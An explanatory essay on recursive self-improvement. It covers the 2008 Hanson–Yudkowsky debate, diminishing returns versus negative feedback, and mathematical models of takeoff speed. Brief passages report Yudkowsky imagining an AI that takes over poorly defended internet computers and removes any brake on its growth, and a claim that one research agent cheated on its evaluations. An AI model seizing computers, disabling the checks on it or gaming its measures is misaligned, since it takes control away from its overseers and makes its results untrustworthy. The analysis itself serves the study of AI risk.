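# Diminishing Returns and Negative Feedback in Recursive Self-Improvement

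## The claim that self-improvement either stalls or runs away

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help more. This process might run away, with each gain bringing the next one sooner, so that the proportional growth rate keeps rising. It might also stall, if the easy gains run out after a few rounds and nothing replaces them. Or AI might improve gradually over years or decades, at a pace that people can follow. Much of the argument about recursive self-improvement is about whether this gradual improvement is likely or a fluke that would need very special conditions.

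The term has a narrow and a broad use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer who did much to popularise it, used it in 2008 to mean an AI that rewrites the algorithms with which it thinks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research organisation Forethought, applies the term to cases ranging from those where humans still do almost all of the work to those where AI does most of it. The broad use fits present practice better, because an AI that helps build its successor is part of the improvement loop even if it never changes its own code. One of Yudkowsky's readers similarly argued in 2008 that if an AI can write a better AI, it hardly matters whether anyone calls the result "self".

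The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that a machine better than any human at all intellectual activities could also design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument gives a reason to think that the step can repeat, but it does not determine the size of the steps or the time between them. Repetition alone does not produce an explosion. If the first machine gains ten points on some scale and each later machine gains half as much as the one before, the gains can continue forever without adding up to more than twenty points.

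### Feedback and diminishing returns

A process has feedback when its output affects its later course. Yudkowsky explained the idea with a bond that pays 10 dollars of interest a year. An owner who spends the interest has received 10 dollars after one year, 20 after two and 30 after three, so the total grows in a straight line. An owner who uses the interest to buy more bonds earns interest on those too. As an illustration, suppose the bond cost 100 dollars, so that it pays 10 per cent. The reinvesting owner has then gained 10 dollars after one year, 21 after two and about 33 after three. After twenty years the gain is about 573 dollars, compared with 200 for the owner who spends the interest.

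If *y* is the return, *t* is time and *m* is the rate, the first case is *y* = *mt*. The second is d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which, starting from one unit of money, has the exponential solution *y* = e^(*mt*). The second case is positive feedback because growth adds to whatever produces the growth.

Yudkowsky used the bond example only as a reason to distrust old trends. A trend from years when the owner spent the interest is a bad guide to the years after he starts reinvesting it. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving equations like these.

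A fortune earning compound interest at 10 per cent neither stalls nor runs away, because it grows by the same percentage every year. It would run away only if that percentage rose as the fortune grew, and stall only if the percentage fell far enough. So positive feedback alone doesn't determine whether growth stalls or runs away, which depends on how the growth rate changes.

The rate could fall for two different reasons. The first is diminishing returns, where each further unit of effort produces less improvement than the one before. Suppose that only a few bonds pay 10 per cent, and that an investor who has bought them all must settle for bonds at 8 per cent, then at 6. The return falls because the best bonds have run out, not because anyone has reacted to the investor's success. The second is negative feedback, where growth causes a response that slows further growth, as crowding does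 in an animal population. Suppose that every bond pays 10 per cent, but the government taxes fortunes more heavily the faster they grow.

Diminishing returns and negative feedback may look alike on a graph, and the same term in a simple equation could stand for either. The distinction still matters, partly because the remedies differ. An investor might get the tax repealed by lobbying, but lobbying would not bring back the good bonds.

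The difference between diminishing returns and negative feedback matters even more for the idea that gradual growth is a fluke. Diminishing returns can hold growth steady only if they offset the positive feedback by the right amount at every level. Growth accelerates if they are slightly too weak and fades if they are slightly too strong. Negative feedback that responds to the speed of growth doesn't need to be matched this precisely, because it strengthens when growth speeds up and weakens when growth slows. A thermostat works the same way, keeping a room near 20 degrees without anyone matching the boiler's output to the heat lost through the walls.

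### The exchange of December 2008

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the debate as a book. Hanson expected gradual change. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, describes him as expecting something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people inventing things over decades or centuries and building on earlier inventions. Yudkowsky expected a fast and local jump, in which one system would become far more capable than anything else within weeks or hours. He called this "FOOM". Hanson said he objected mainly to the "local" part, while most other critics objected to the "fast" part. The exchange about negative feedback concerned speed and took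 place in the comments under Yudkowsky's posts of 1 and 2 December.

Yudkowsky based his argument on two historical cases in which the improver stayed roughly constant. Natural selection, which has no insight, improved brains at a pace he took to be roughly linear or mildly accelerating. Human brains, which changed little throughout recorded history, then produced knowledge and technology at an exponential or slightly faster pace. A self-improving AI would differ because its work would change how it thinks. Since constant improvers had already produced steady or accelerating progress, Yudkowsky saw no reasonable way for an improver that was itself improving to produce progress at a human pace. He argued that it should "either flatline or blow up", and that only an "exactly right law of diminishing returns" would carry it through what he called the soft takeoff keyhole.

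He thought that a young AI left to itself would stall almost at once, and that human programmers would have to push it along until its improvements were large enough to set off further ones. He also conceded that the curves might change character just beyond the part of history anyone has seen, or that intelligent design might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution did not, but he thought both unlikely.

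Phil Goetz, a reader who had helped design software for DARPA, the US military's research agency, to let AI programs share code, called the keyhole sentence the most important and most controversial claim in the post. He understood the intuition behind it, but wrote that it was convincing only to someone who assumed there was no negative feedback anywhere in the process, which seemed unlikely to him.

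In the same comment, Goetz made a second, separate argument. He held that the growth of knowledge reinforces itself only while knowledge keeps spreading into new fields. People who keep working on one problem, such as a cure for cancer or a faster chip, get logarithmic returns, meaning they need exponentially growing resources to keep producing results at a constant rate. He credited this to Nicholas Rescher's work in the 1970s and 1980s, and inferred that an AI that kept studying how to improve itself would also get only logarithmic returns.

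This second argument is about diminishing returns, and if it is right, a stall, or at least slow progress, is more likely. The point about negative feedback is instead a reason to doubt that the middle ground between stalling and running away is narrow.

Another commenter, apparently Michael Vassar, called Goetz's point more substantial and precise than anything Hanson had yet offered. The attribution is inferred from Yudkowsky's crediting Vassar with an observation about chess that appears in the same run of remarks. The commenter asked the two men to discuss the evidence on whether strong enough negative feedback exists and whether a law of diminishing returns of just the right kind does.

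Yudkowsky replied by asking Goetz to name a plausible example of an actual negative feedback, rather than a law of diminishing returns, which he said history had already nearly ruled out. He also asked why the AI would not "just stomp on the mechanism" if one existed. He offered a human example, the governments and bureaucracies that hinder growth when times are good, but dismissed it because he thought it came from human stupidity and conflicting incentives, which an AI would not share.

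The challenge is strong against brakes that come from human folly. It is much weaker against brakes outside the AI's reach, such as the time a factory needs to make chips, and Yudkowsky gave no argument that all the brakes would come from folly. Goetz did suggest some brakes, among them the tendency of any system to grow as complicated as it can bear, but his main reply was about standards of proof. He wrote that diminishing returns exist and are powerful, and that nobody can judge their strength by eye. He did not dispute that FOOM was probable. For the claim that it was almost inevitable, he wrote, "I want to see equations worked out with specific numbers", especially because other smart people were hand-waving and reaching different conclusions. When a reader cited the long record of growth in the computer industry, Goetz answered that someone would first have to show how to apply those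 numbers to a self-improving AI. He wanted a model built from the ground up, with ranges of reasonable values and some way of validating it.

In his post of 2 December, Yudkowsky made only qualitative predictions. He argued that real development would include sudden jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls, and that recursion would magnify every irregularity. He imagined an AI that still needs fifty years to make the changes it has already planned, and then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet or rents a great many. With the same algorithms and far more computing power, its self-improvement might go from very slow to runaway, much as a pile of uranium goes critical when more is added.

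Goetz thought that if the path couldn't be calculated, the proper conclusion was "I don't know what will happen", and nobody could then say that the rise might take an hour or a day but not six months. He accepted that a lower bound on the growth curve could be enough to show that FOOM was inevitable, even without an exact forecast.

Yudkowsky replied that someone who can't predict exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go can still know that the gap it must pass through to hit the Earth is small. He expected AI to miss the narrow band of speeds that feels normal to people, just as most of the universe is far too hot or far too cold for life.

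Yudkowsky's reply is logically valid, but a small gap is hard to hit only when nothing is steering. Negative feedback is a form of steering, so the asteroid comparison assumes that there is no such feedback, which is what Goetz had questioned. The reply also depends on which laws of returns are likely and which are rare, and Yudkowsky's only basis for judging that was his reading of history.

Some of the disagreement was about timing. Goetz agreed that things would one day happen too fast for humans, but he doubted this would be so in the first year or decade, when people would still be doing the work of improving the AI and building parts for it. In a later comment he complained that he kept saying the climb to the first genius-level AI might go at a human pace, and that Yudkowsky kept answering that the climb must eventually go much faster, though both claims can be true. The two sides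 largely agreed that ultimate limits exist. When a reader pointed out that mathematics limits what any intelligence can achieve, as Claude Shannon's theorem limits the error-free capacity of a communication channel, Yudkowsky agreed but replied that the limits could lie so far above the human level that they would make no difference to his forecast.

### What goes into an AI model

The debaters of 2008 mostly pictured a program that edits its own source code. One commenter guessed that a working AI would instead have rather little code, already well optimised, and that its mind would consist mainly of learned coefficients and connections, which is close to what happened. A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training processes enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts those numbers towards better answers. The data include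 text, images, computer code and, increasingly, practice problems whose answers a program can check. Training takes computing power, or compute, which comes from large numbers of specialised chips and the electricity to run them. It also depends on algorithms, which include the design of the network, the training method and many smaller tricks. A better algorithm reaches the same performance with less compute. Researchers usually find better algorithms by testing ideas in experiments, often small training runs, and keeping what works. These experiments also use compute, as does every running copy of a finished model.

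The self-improvement loop can run through several of these inputs, but greater intelligence increases some more readily than others. An AI that writes code or proposes experiments immediately adds to the supply of research labour, and it can produce practice problems for the next model. It cannot create a chip factory by thought alone, and a two-month training run takes that long whoever designed it, until someone finds a way to shorten it. Such an input is a bottleneck when its scarcity limits output however plentiful the others are. A bottleneck is neither a law of nature about ideas nor a reaction to growth, and the 2008 exchange touched on it only in passing.

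Neither Goetz nor Yudkowsky measured anything, and the exchange ended without the model that Goetz had asked for. It left open how fast the returns to AI research diminish, and how fast they would have to diminish for self-improvement to stall rather than run away. Nobody had settled whether the history of evolution and human science is evidence about a process that changes whatever is doing the improving, or whether there are negative feedbacks that a capable AI could not remove. A more basic question was how work on an ordinary problem could change the mind doing the work, a step that Yudkowsky thought set AI apart from every earlier kind of progress.

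## How solving a problem can improve the solver

An engineer's design for a bridge depends on a long chain of earlier work. Evolution built the engineer's brain, people with such brains worked out the methods of science, and scientists used those methods to learn how gravity acts on a structure. Yudkowsky divided this chain into five levels in a post of 1 December 2008, which is included in his book with Hanson, though he admitted that the boundaries between them are partly arbitrary. The table shows the levels for a human engineer and for an AI writing a better method of retrieving memories.

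| Level | What it contains | Human engineer | AI working on memory retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The concrete task | Designing a bridge | Writing a better retrieval algorithm |
| Knowledge | Facts about the world | How gravity loads a beam | How existing search methods work |
| Metaknowledge | Knowledge of how to find things out | Mathematics and the experimental method | How to test one algorithm against another |
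| Cognitive | The algorithms with which the mind thinks | The brain circuits behind vision and memory | The AI's own algorithms, including the one that retrieves its memories |
| Metacognitive | Whatever designs those thinking algorithms | Natural selection | Human programmers, and later perhaps the AI |

The cognitive level is the easiest to overlook because people can't observe it directly. An engineer can explain why she chose a suspension bridge, but she can't observe how her visual cortex turned light into a view of the river.

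### An AI that rewrites its own memory

Yudkowsky's first example is writing a chess program. A human programmer uses her knowledge of chess and programming, and a brain that evolution designed. A sufficiently advanced AI could do the same job with its own knowledge and with algorithms that programmers designed. The two cases are otherwise alike, and in both the finished program leaves its author's mind as it was.

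Suppose an AI stores and retrieves its memories with an algorithm X, and someone asks it to write a better one. It treats this as another programming task. It uses X to recall what it knows about search methods, then drafts and tests alternatives until it has an improved algorithm, X+1. A human programmer who did this would still have the same memory as before, but the AI can replace X with X+1 in its own code. If someone later asks for X+2, the AI will use X+1 to search its memory for ideas, and it may find a useful one that X would have missed.

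Closing the loop means that the AI's object-level work now includes designing thinking algorithms, which is the function of the metacognitive level.

After writing a better algorithm, an AI still has to install it. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, lists what a self-improving AI would need: a model of itself, access to its own code and the ability to understand it, and a goal that gives it a reason to start. Drucker, a reader of Yudkowsky's post, doubted that anyone could replace part of a complex running program without breaking it. Other readers answered that telephone switches and network routers accept such upgrades without stopping. But engineers designed the switches for this, and Hanson thought that minds are more like cities, whose parts depend on one another so intricately that gradual change works best. Yudkowsky accepted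 that a badly written AI might be too messy to gain much from editing itself, but he expected a well-designed one to understand its own parts and to reason about a change before making it.

### Why he thought science was different

When many people told Yudkowsky that humanity had long been improving itself, he replied that "inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry." Science gave people better methods and far more knowledge, but the brains that used them stayed much the same. He thought people underrate the brain's contribution because they see it vary only when they compare themselves with chimpanzees. He also pointed to older AI programs into which researchers had typed many facts. Without good thinking algorithms, he wrote, such a program only played back human words, like a tape recorder.

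A reader named Pearson objected that brains do change. Adults grow new cells in the hippocampus, and blind people who read braille devote more of the brain to their fingers. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the rules by which the brain adapts, and that these stay constant while the connections change. Pearson answered that nobody knows how deep the adaptation goes, or whether the rules are fixed. That was a fair point about the brain, but the distinction is still useful because a system that learns more under the same learning rule differs from one that acquires a better rule.

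In humans, each level mostly influences the levels below it. Evolution shaped brains, and people with those brains developed methods, used them to accumulate knowledge, and applied both to building bridges and farming. Yudkowsky described each level as roughly an integral, or running total, of the work done by the levels above it. The lower levels had feedback loops, since knowledge led to more knowledge and farming fed more people who could specialise, but building bridges did not change the design of the brain.

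In a self-improving AI, the output of the lowest level determines how fast the highest level changes, so a gain at any level can pass through all the others and return to where it started. The gain may return larger or smaller, so the feedback can lead to either runaway improvement or a stall.

### Turning what an AI learns into ability

James Andrix, another reader, argued that once an AI can rewrite itself, anything it learns to do can become part of the way it thinks. He imagined an AI that has learned to recognise dog breeds. It could trace how it does this, find that its general learning process had produced an inefficient method, and write a better one directly into its code. It would then no longer have to think each case through. People can't do this, Andrix wrote, because they have no access to their own algorithms and hardly any to their own memories.

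This would be an advantage, but a better dog recogniser would help an AI with AI research only by freeing some computing time. For self-improvement to be recursive, the AI has to improve at skills that help it find further improvements, such as programming or judging which experiments are worth running.

Andrix also assumed that the AI could read its own workings. LessWrong's entry on recursive self-improvement argues that neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves than a "seed AI", an AI designed for the purpose. This seems right for direct editing. A neural network has no separate memory algorithm to replace, because the same billions of numbers store its knowledge and are used for its thinking. Today's systems have to turn what they learn into ability in other ways. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes systems that revise their own outputs,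 adapt the software around them, train on data they generate and increasingly do AI research. Revising an output has no lasting effect on the system itself, but the other three methods can have lasting effects.

Retraining changes the model's parameters, for example by making it more likely to produce attempts like those that solved its practice problems. The next version can often solve on the first try problems that took its predecessor many tries. This resembles Andrix's dog example, though nobody, including the AI, has to understand the method that training finds. If a program can't check the answer to a problem, the model may have to supply the feedback itself, as in Meta AI's work on "self-rewarding" language models, an example from PrivacyTools' copy of Wikipedia's article on recursive self-improvement. Retraining alone doesn't change the learning rule, so in Yudkowsky's terms it is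 closer to a brain learning than to a brain acquiring new rules of adaptation.

A new training algorithm changes the learning rule. An AI that finds a better training method or network design affects how every later model learns, and this is the closest match to the collapse of levels that Yudkowsky described. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, uses a language model to design and optimise algorithms, starting from an initial algorithm and a measure of performance. Researchers are also testing whether AI can take over parts of training. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, held a workshop on recursive self-improvement whose *Oral Session II* (2026) included a talk on whether AI agents can automate post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model after its main training. A better method helps only when someone trains a model with it, and that model is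 usually a successor to the one that found the method.

An AI can also edit the software around a model, which developers call a harness, while the model's numbers stay fixed. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) describes how a harness can organise a model's work into steps, give it files that serve as lasting memory, and run additional agents for parts of a task. In 2023 an agent called Voyager learned to play *Minecraft* by writing small programs and saving the ones that worked in a library, which is roughly what Andrix had in mind. STOP, a system from 2024, used a fixed language model to improve the program directing it. Another talk in the same ICLR session was about agents that learn better designs for their own memory. This is very close to Yudkowsky's example, except that the memory is outside the model.

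Harness edits need no training run and can take effect as soon as the program restarts, but the model that proposes the next edit is no more capable than before. A better harness can also produce more successful attempts to retrain the model on, and the retrained model may then write a better harness. Weng (2026) expected the core model to absorb many harness improvements eventually, though someone would still have to specify the goals and the context.

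### Whether the loop is new

In his reply to the post, Hanson wrote that anyone can present a new thing as unprecedented or as one more example of something familiar, depending on which abstractions they emphasise. Past growth had sometimes opened new channels for further growth, and he wanted to know how similar those cases were to an AI that gets smarter and can then change its own design in more and better ways.

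Yudkowsky answered that an abstraction too coarse to include the new feedback loop can't show what the loop will do. He compared Hanson's approach to extrapolating a bird's flight beyond the atmosphere. This is a good reason to distrust the old trend, but we would still need another way to estimate how much improvement the loop will produce.

Hanson cited the case of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not seem to make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky attributed much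 of the difference between Engelbart's failure and the success of human brains to "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input or changes its structure. Both explanations fit Engelbart's case, which counts against the idea that any set of tools that improves tools will take off, but is weaker evidence about a loop that also changes the thinker.

Tim Tyler, another reader, denied that the loop was new. He argued that brains had influenced the design of later brains because intelligent ancestors had chosen their mates. Culture had been improving itself for even longer than computers had, and computers had spent decades helping engineers design the next computers. He thought it misleading to look only at the brain, because people think with the help of culture and machines.

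Yudkowsky's direct reply dealt only with mate choice. A woman choosing a mate in prehistory did not foresee that a small change in his visual cortex would make other useful changes possible later. Her choice added selection pressure but no insight into how brains work. Tyler later nearly conceded this when he wrote that intelligent selection had happened in the past but intelligent design would be new. Tyler's point about computers is harder to dismiss. Engineers run their design software on the latest chips, so part of the work of making chips gets faster with each round. But the engineers don't think any faster, and they still decide what to build. Tyler expected a dramatic change once people were no longer part of the loop. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed more about whether a loop with people in it already counts as closed than about where the process might lead.

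### What counts as a better algorithm

Hal Finney, a professional programmer, asked by what measure the new memory algorithm would be better. It might store memories more efficiently but retrieve them less well, or give better answers more slowly. The AI might also work on X for a while and find nothing to improve, since Finney expected that he could improve only a few standard algorithms much himself. He wondered whether the example was different from an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into faster machine code and can make itself faster without becoming smarter.

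Yudkowsky replied that a sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for. It could value a change by how much it expected the change to help with its goals, much as a firm puts a money value on a new machine. He agreed that without that insight, human programmers would have to do most of the work. Andrix added that programmers make such trade-offs whenever they improve a program, and that a superhuman AI should be at least as good at them.

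Even a solver that knows what to value may need many tests to measure it. Turchin cites a chess programmer's estimate that someone would need more than 10,000 games to confirm a 1 per cent improvement in a chess program, such as 5,050 wins against 4,950. If no games end in draws, that score is only one standard deviation above an even one, and luck alone would give an equally matched program a lead at least that large about one time in six. A program with that edge would need about 40,000 games to get two standard deviations ahead on average. A program that wins 55 per cent of its games, ten times the advantage, would need only about 400. When improvements become ten times smaller, detecting them takes a hundred times as much testing, which is itself a source of diminishing returns.

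A system may also learn to score well without getting better at anything else. The newsletter *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) relays a claim by the company Weco AI that, without supervision, one of its agents rewrote another, a research agent, through seven versions in eight days. Weco scored the versions on a measure that the research agent could not manipulate, and that agent's rate of cheating fell from 63 to 34 per cent. If the claim holds up, such a measure helps reduce cheating, but the remaining rate is still high.

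Finney's comparison with a compiler fits only some improvements. If X+1 returns the same memories as X in half the time, the AI will reach the same ideas sooner. But if X+1 finds relevant memories that X would have missed, the AI may have ideas it would never have had otherwise, including ideas about its own design.

### A loop that closes by degrees

Yudkowsky expected recursion to bring no benefit while programmers were still driving the AI's progress, and then a sudden change once the AI understood AI theory as human researchers do. Goetz thought that self-improvement would start more gradually if people added one cognitive skill at a time. If an AI had to be able to rewrite an AI textbook before it took off, people might have years or decades of warning.

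The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has a more general argument for gradual change. For most things people want to build, a slightly worse version is almost as good and easier to build, so if many people are trying, someone will build the worse version first. An AI that can do some AI research should therefore come before one that can do most of it, which should come before one that can do all of it. The argument is weaker for abilities that don't work until every part is in place. Yudkowsky thought general intelligence might be one of these, though he called the evidence from human evolution only a light suggestion.

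So far, programming at AI companies has followed the gradual pattern. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from June 2026, the AI model Claude writes 80 per cent of the code at Anthropic, its developer, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview release of the programming tool Claude Code. Willison (2026) describes a chart of OpenAI's daily spending on AI per researcher, which rose from almost nothing in February to about 600 dollars in late August. Neither figure measures how much of the whole improvement loop AI does, because people may still decide what the code is for and which results to trust. But AI already does a large part of the work while people do the rest, so the loop can be partly closed.

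A partly closed loop can multiply the improvements people contribute without making the total unlimited, so the outcome need not be all or nothing. Yudkowsky borrowed the letter *k* from nuclear physics, where it stands for the number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Let *k* here be the average number of further improvements that AI finds as a result of each improvement, and suppose that people contribute ten improvements a year. If *k* is 0.5, those ten lead to five more, the five lead to two or three more, and so on, up to a total of 20. For *k* below 1, the total is 10/(1 − *k*), which gives 100 at *k* = 0.9 and 1,000 at *k* = 0.99. If *k* stays at 1 or above, the total has no limit, and improvement continues even if people stop contributing.

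An AI working alone at *k* = 0.5 would soon stop improving, as Yudkowsky said a young AI would. But people keep working on it too, and with its help they make twice as many improvements as they would alone. Progress then neither stalls nor runs away, and this doesn't require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. The all-or-nothing argument can apply only once the loop can sustain itself without people, so Goetz and Christiano have a good case that progress before that point could be gradual.

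Steady progress in automating research could still lead to a very abrupt change near the end if the further improvements arrive quickly. Raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total by a quarter, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 increases it tenfold. But *k* might not rise that far. More capable AI would tend to raise it, while it would tend to fall as the easier improvements ran out.

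## Which laws of returns stall and which run away

Yudkowsky's factor *k*, the average number of further improvements that each one leads to, determines whether the total number of improvements in a chain is limited, but not how long the chain takes. At *k* = 1.1, the number of new improvements per round grows tenfold in about 24 rounds, which is less than a month if a round takes a day and 240 years if it takes a decade. This count also assumes that each improvement helps to find others only once, whereas a better memory algorithm keeps helping for as long as the AI uses it. To include both time and lasting benefits, models commonly use a differential equation that gives the speed of progress at each level of technology.

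### One equation with three outcomes

The usual equation is d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*, where *A* is the level of AI technology, *k* is now a constant that sets the overall speed, and *p* is the growth exponent. Doubling *A* multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^*p*.

- At *p* = 1, doubling *A* exactly doubles the speed. *A* grows by the same percentage every year, like the fortune of the bond owner who reinvests his interest.
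- Below 1, *A* keeps growing but the percentage falls towards zero. At *p* = 0.5, for example, *A* eventually grows with the square of time, and at *p* = 0 it rises in a straight line.
- Above 1, the percentage keeps rising, which is runaway growth. The equation then makes *A* infinite at a definite date, called a finite-time singularity. The date shows where the equation must fail, since hardly anyone expects infinite technology.

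Under this equation, *A* eventually passes every level, even at *p* = 0.5, so growth never stalls completely. The best-known equation for growth that levels off is the logistic equation, d*A*/d*t* = *kA*(1 − *A*/*K*). While *A* is small compared with *K*, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As *A* approaches *K*, that term and the growth rate both approach zero.

Goetz's logarithmic returns lie between slow growth and a stall. Suppose an AI's intelligence is the logarithm of all the research done so far, and research accumulates at a rate equal to the AI's intelligence. If intelligence starts at 1, it reaches about 9 after 1,000 units of time and less than 17 after a million. Intelligence never stops growing, but its growth eventually becomes too slow for anyone living through it to notice.

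In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets the rate of change in intelligence equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance, according to *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the book. Optimization power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. If AI does all the work, optimization power might rise in proportion to the system's intelligence, *A*. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, and linear if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to *A*. For runaway growth, recalcitrance would have to fall as the system improves, or optimization power would have to rise more than proportionally.

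The ratio helps organise the problem, but the outcome depends on how its two quantities change. Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance could be low near the human level. One was that a human-level AI able to read very fast would learn a great deal once it had access to the internet. A commenter in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion replied that developers would already have used such an easy gain to reach human level. That was a good prediction, since developers now train models on huge amounts of internet text from the start. Another reader suggested that an AI might be unable to use these resources until some late step in its design, but admitted that the existence of such a step would need explaining.

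Yudkowsky had in mind a chain of equations in which several levels feed one another, and a single equation for *A* may seem too simple for that. *Why AI may not foom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried a model with two quantities, thinking ability and knowledge about how to improve thinking. Each grew in proportion to the product of the two, and the model produced a sudden, extremely sharp takeoff for a variety of settings. This is because two quantities that rise together and multiply each other behave like one quantity squared, which makes *p* in effect 2. If their effects added up instead, growth would be exponential.

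When two kinds of research speed each other up, their combined growth can run away even if each has diminishing returns on its own, though this isn't guaranteed. Suppose we measure progress in each kind with a quantity, and both quantities grow at a speed proportional to the first raised to the power 0.6 times the second raised to the power 0.6. Doubling either one alone raises the speed by only about half. Doubling both raises it by a factor of 2.3, so the exponent for the system is 1.2, which is above 1, and growth runs away. Evidence that one kind of research has diminishing returns therefore isn't enough to rule out runaway growth in the whole system.

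### How narrow the keyhole is

One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that the growth rate in the compound-interest equation can take any value, and that no particular value separates fast growth from slow. *Why AI may not foom* similarly points out that rabbit populations and bank balances both grow exponentially, but slowly enough for people to understand and control.

The objection is right about the growth rate, but the keyhole argument is more naturally read as a claim about the exponent. If *p* is slightly above 1, growth eventually outpaces every exponential, and if it is slightly below 1, the growth rate keeps falling. Yudkowsky's answer to Goetz, that one can judge the size of a target without predicting the path, would apply here too, but it requires someone to measure the target.

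Suppose that *A* is doubling once a year at the start, which is a starting growth rate *g* of ln 2, or about 0.69 a year. The time it takes to grow by a factor *F* is

*t* = (*F*^(1 − *p*) − 1) / ((1 − *p*)*g*)

or ln *F*/*g* when *p* is exactly 1. For a thousandfold rise, which is about ten doublings, the formula gives these times:

| Growth exponent *p* | Time for a thousandfold rise | Time for the last doubling, from 500 to 1,000 | Date at which the model becomes infinite |
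|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88 years | 27 years | Never |
| 0.8 | 21.5 years | 3.7 years | Never |
| 1 | 10 years | 1 year | Never |
| 1.2 | 5.4 years | 14 weeks | 7.2 years |
| 1.5 | 2.8 years | 2 weeks | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 1.4 years | 13 hours | 1.4 years |

If a human timescale means that the whole rise takes between 3 and 30 years, any exponent from about 0.72 to 1.46 fits. *Why AI may not foom* expresses this more intuitively by sorting the possible improvements into groups, each of which doubles the quality of the software. If each group is exactly twice as hard as the one before, doublings arrive at a steady pace, because the AI has become twice as good at the work. If the difficulty grows faster than that, progress slows, and if it grows more slowly, progress speeds up. The range of exponents above corresponds to each group being between about 1.45 and 2.4 times as hard as the one before.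 Only growth that stays exponential forever requires a ratio of exactly 2.

That keyhole is fairly wide, but two features of the table support Yudkowsky's argument. At *p* = 1.5 the whole rise takes nearly three years but the last doubling takes two weeks, so people who coped well with the first two years might not be able to keep up at the end. The band also narrows for larger rises, because with exponents further below 1 they take more than 30 years. For a millionfold rise to take 3 to 30 years, the exponent has to lie between about 0.94 and 1.48.

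The starting rate matters at least as much as the exponent. All the times in the table are inversely proportional to it, so if *A* starts by doubling ten times a year, they become ten times shorter. Exponential growth would then produce a thousandfold rise in one year, and the exponents that produce this rise in 3 to 30 years would fall to between about 0.27 and 0.72. If *A* starts by doubling once a decade, that range is about 1.46 to 5.8. A human pace could therefore require strongly diminishing, roughly constant or strongly increasing returns, depending on how fast AI is improving when it takes over the research.

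*Why AI may not foom* tried to estimate this starting rate by imagining an AI in 2080 as capable as the whole community of AI researchers, after 80 years of work on its software. Each year the AI would add one year of research to the existing 80, a growth rate of 1.25 per cent. The post gave a doubling time of about 58 years, though the figure should be nearer 55. At that starting rate, a thousandfold rise would take 80 years even with *p* = 2.

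The estimate is probably much too low, because it assumes that every past year of research improved the software by the same amount. If the software was already improving by a large percentage each year when the AI took over, the AI would start at that rate. Still, the example shows that progress can stay slow after an AI matches all human researchers, if the humans were progressing slowly.

People who have surveyed the models have formed opposite impressions. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, concluded that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. The wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*, which collects Yudkowsky's statements about the keyhole, records the contrary view that mathematical models typically give a soft takeoff. Both can be true of the same equation. An exponent of 1.2 leads to infinity, but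 if growth starts at one doubling a year, a thousandfold rise takes more than five years.

The wiki page includes another argument by Yudkowsky, about levels of ability rather than speed. After the AI program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, he wrote that the human level is a small, undistinguished region among all possible levels of skill. He thought AI had been roughly equal to the best players for about a week. But AI can pass through the human level quickly without runaway growth. An AI whose ability steadily doubles every year goes from 10 per cent below a human standard to 10 per cent above it in three and a half months.

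How likely AI is to pass through the keyhole between stalling and running away depends on which exponents and starting rates are likely. The equation doesn't give those, so they have to be estimated from data on AI research.

### Runaway growth that never becomes infinite

In the equation with *A*^*p*, any exponent above 1 makes *A* infinite at a definite date. In his 2026 paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, showed that this result comes from the form of the equation, and that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time.

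He replaced *A*^*p* with an unspecified function *f*, so that d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*). At any level, a small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*). Adding up these times over every level from the starting point *A*₀ to infinity gives the total time needed:

*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), taken from *A*₀ to ∞

If *f* stays positive, the model has a finite-time singularity exactly when this integral is finite. For *f*(*A*) = *A*^*p*, the integral is finite whenever *p* is greater than 1.

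Ord's main counterexample is d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*. The proportional growth rate is log *A*, which rises without limit as *A* grows, so *A* eventually overtakes every exponential. But the time taken to reach a given *A* grows as log(log *A*), the integral of 1/(*A* log *A*). This also rises without limit, so *A* never becomes infinite in finite time. The solution is the double exponential *A*₀^(e^*t*). Starting from *A*₀ = 2, *A* is about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

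If time is measured in years, this curve also starts at the table's growth rate of ln 2 a year. It rises a thousandfold in 2.4 years, while the curve with *p* = 1.5 takes 2.8 years and becomes infinite soon afterwards. Whether a model reaches infinity is therefore a poor guide to how fast it rises through the levels that matter.

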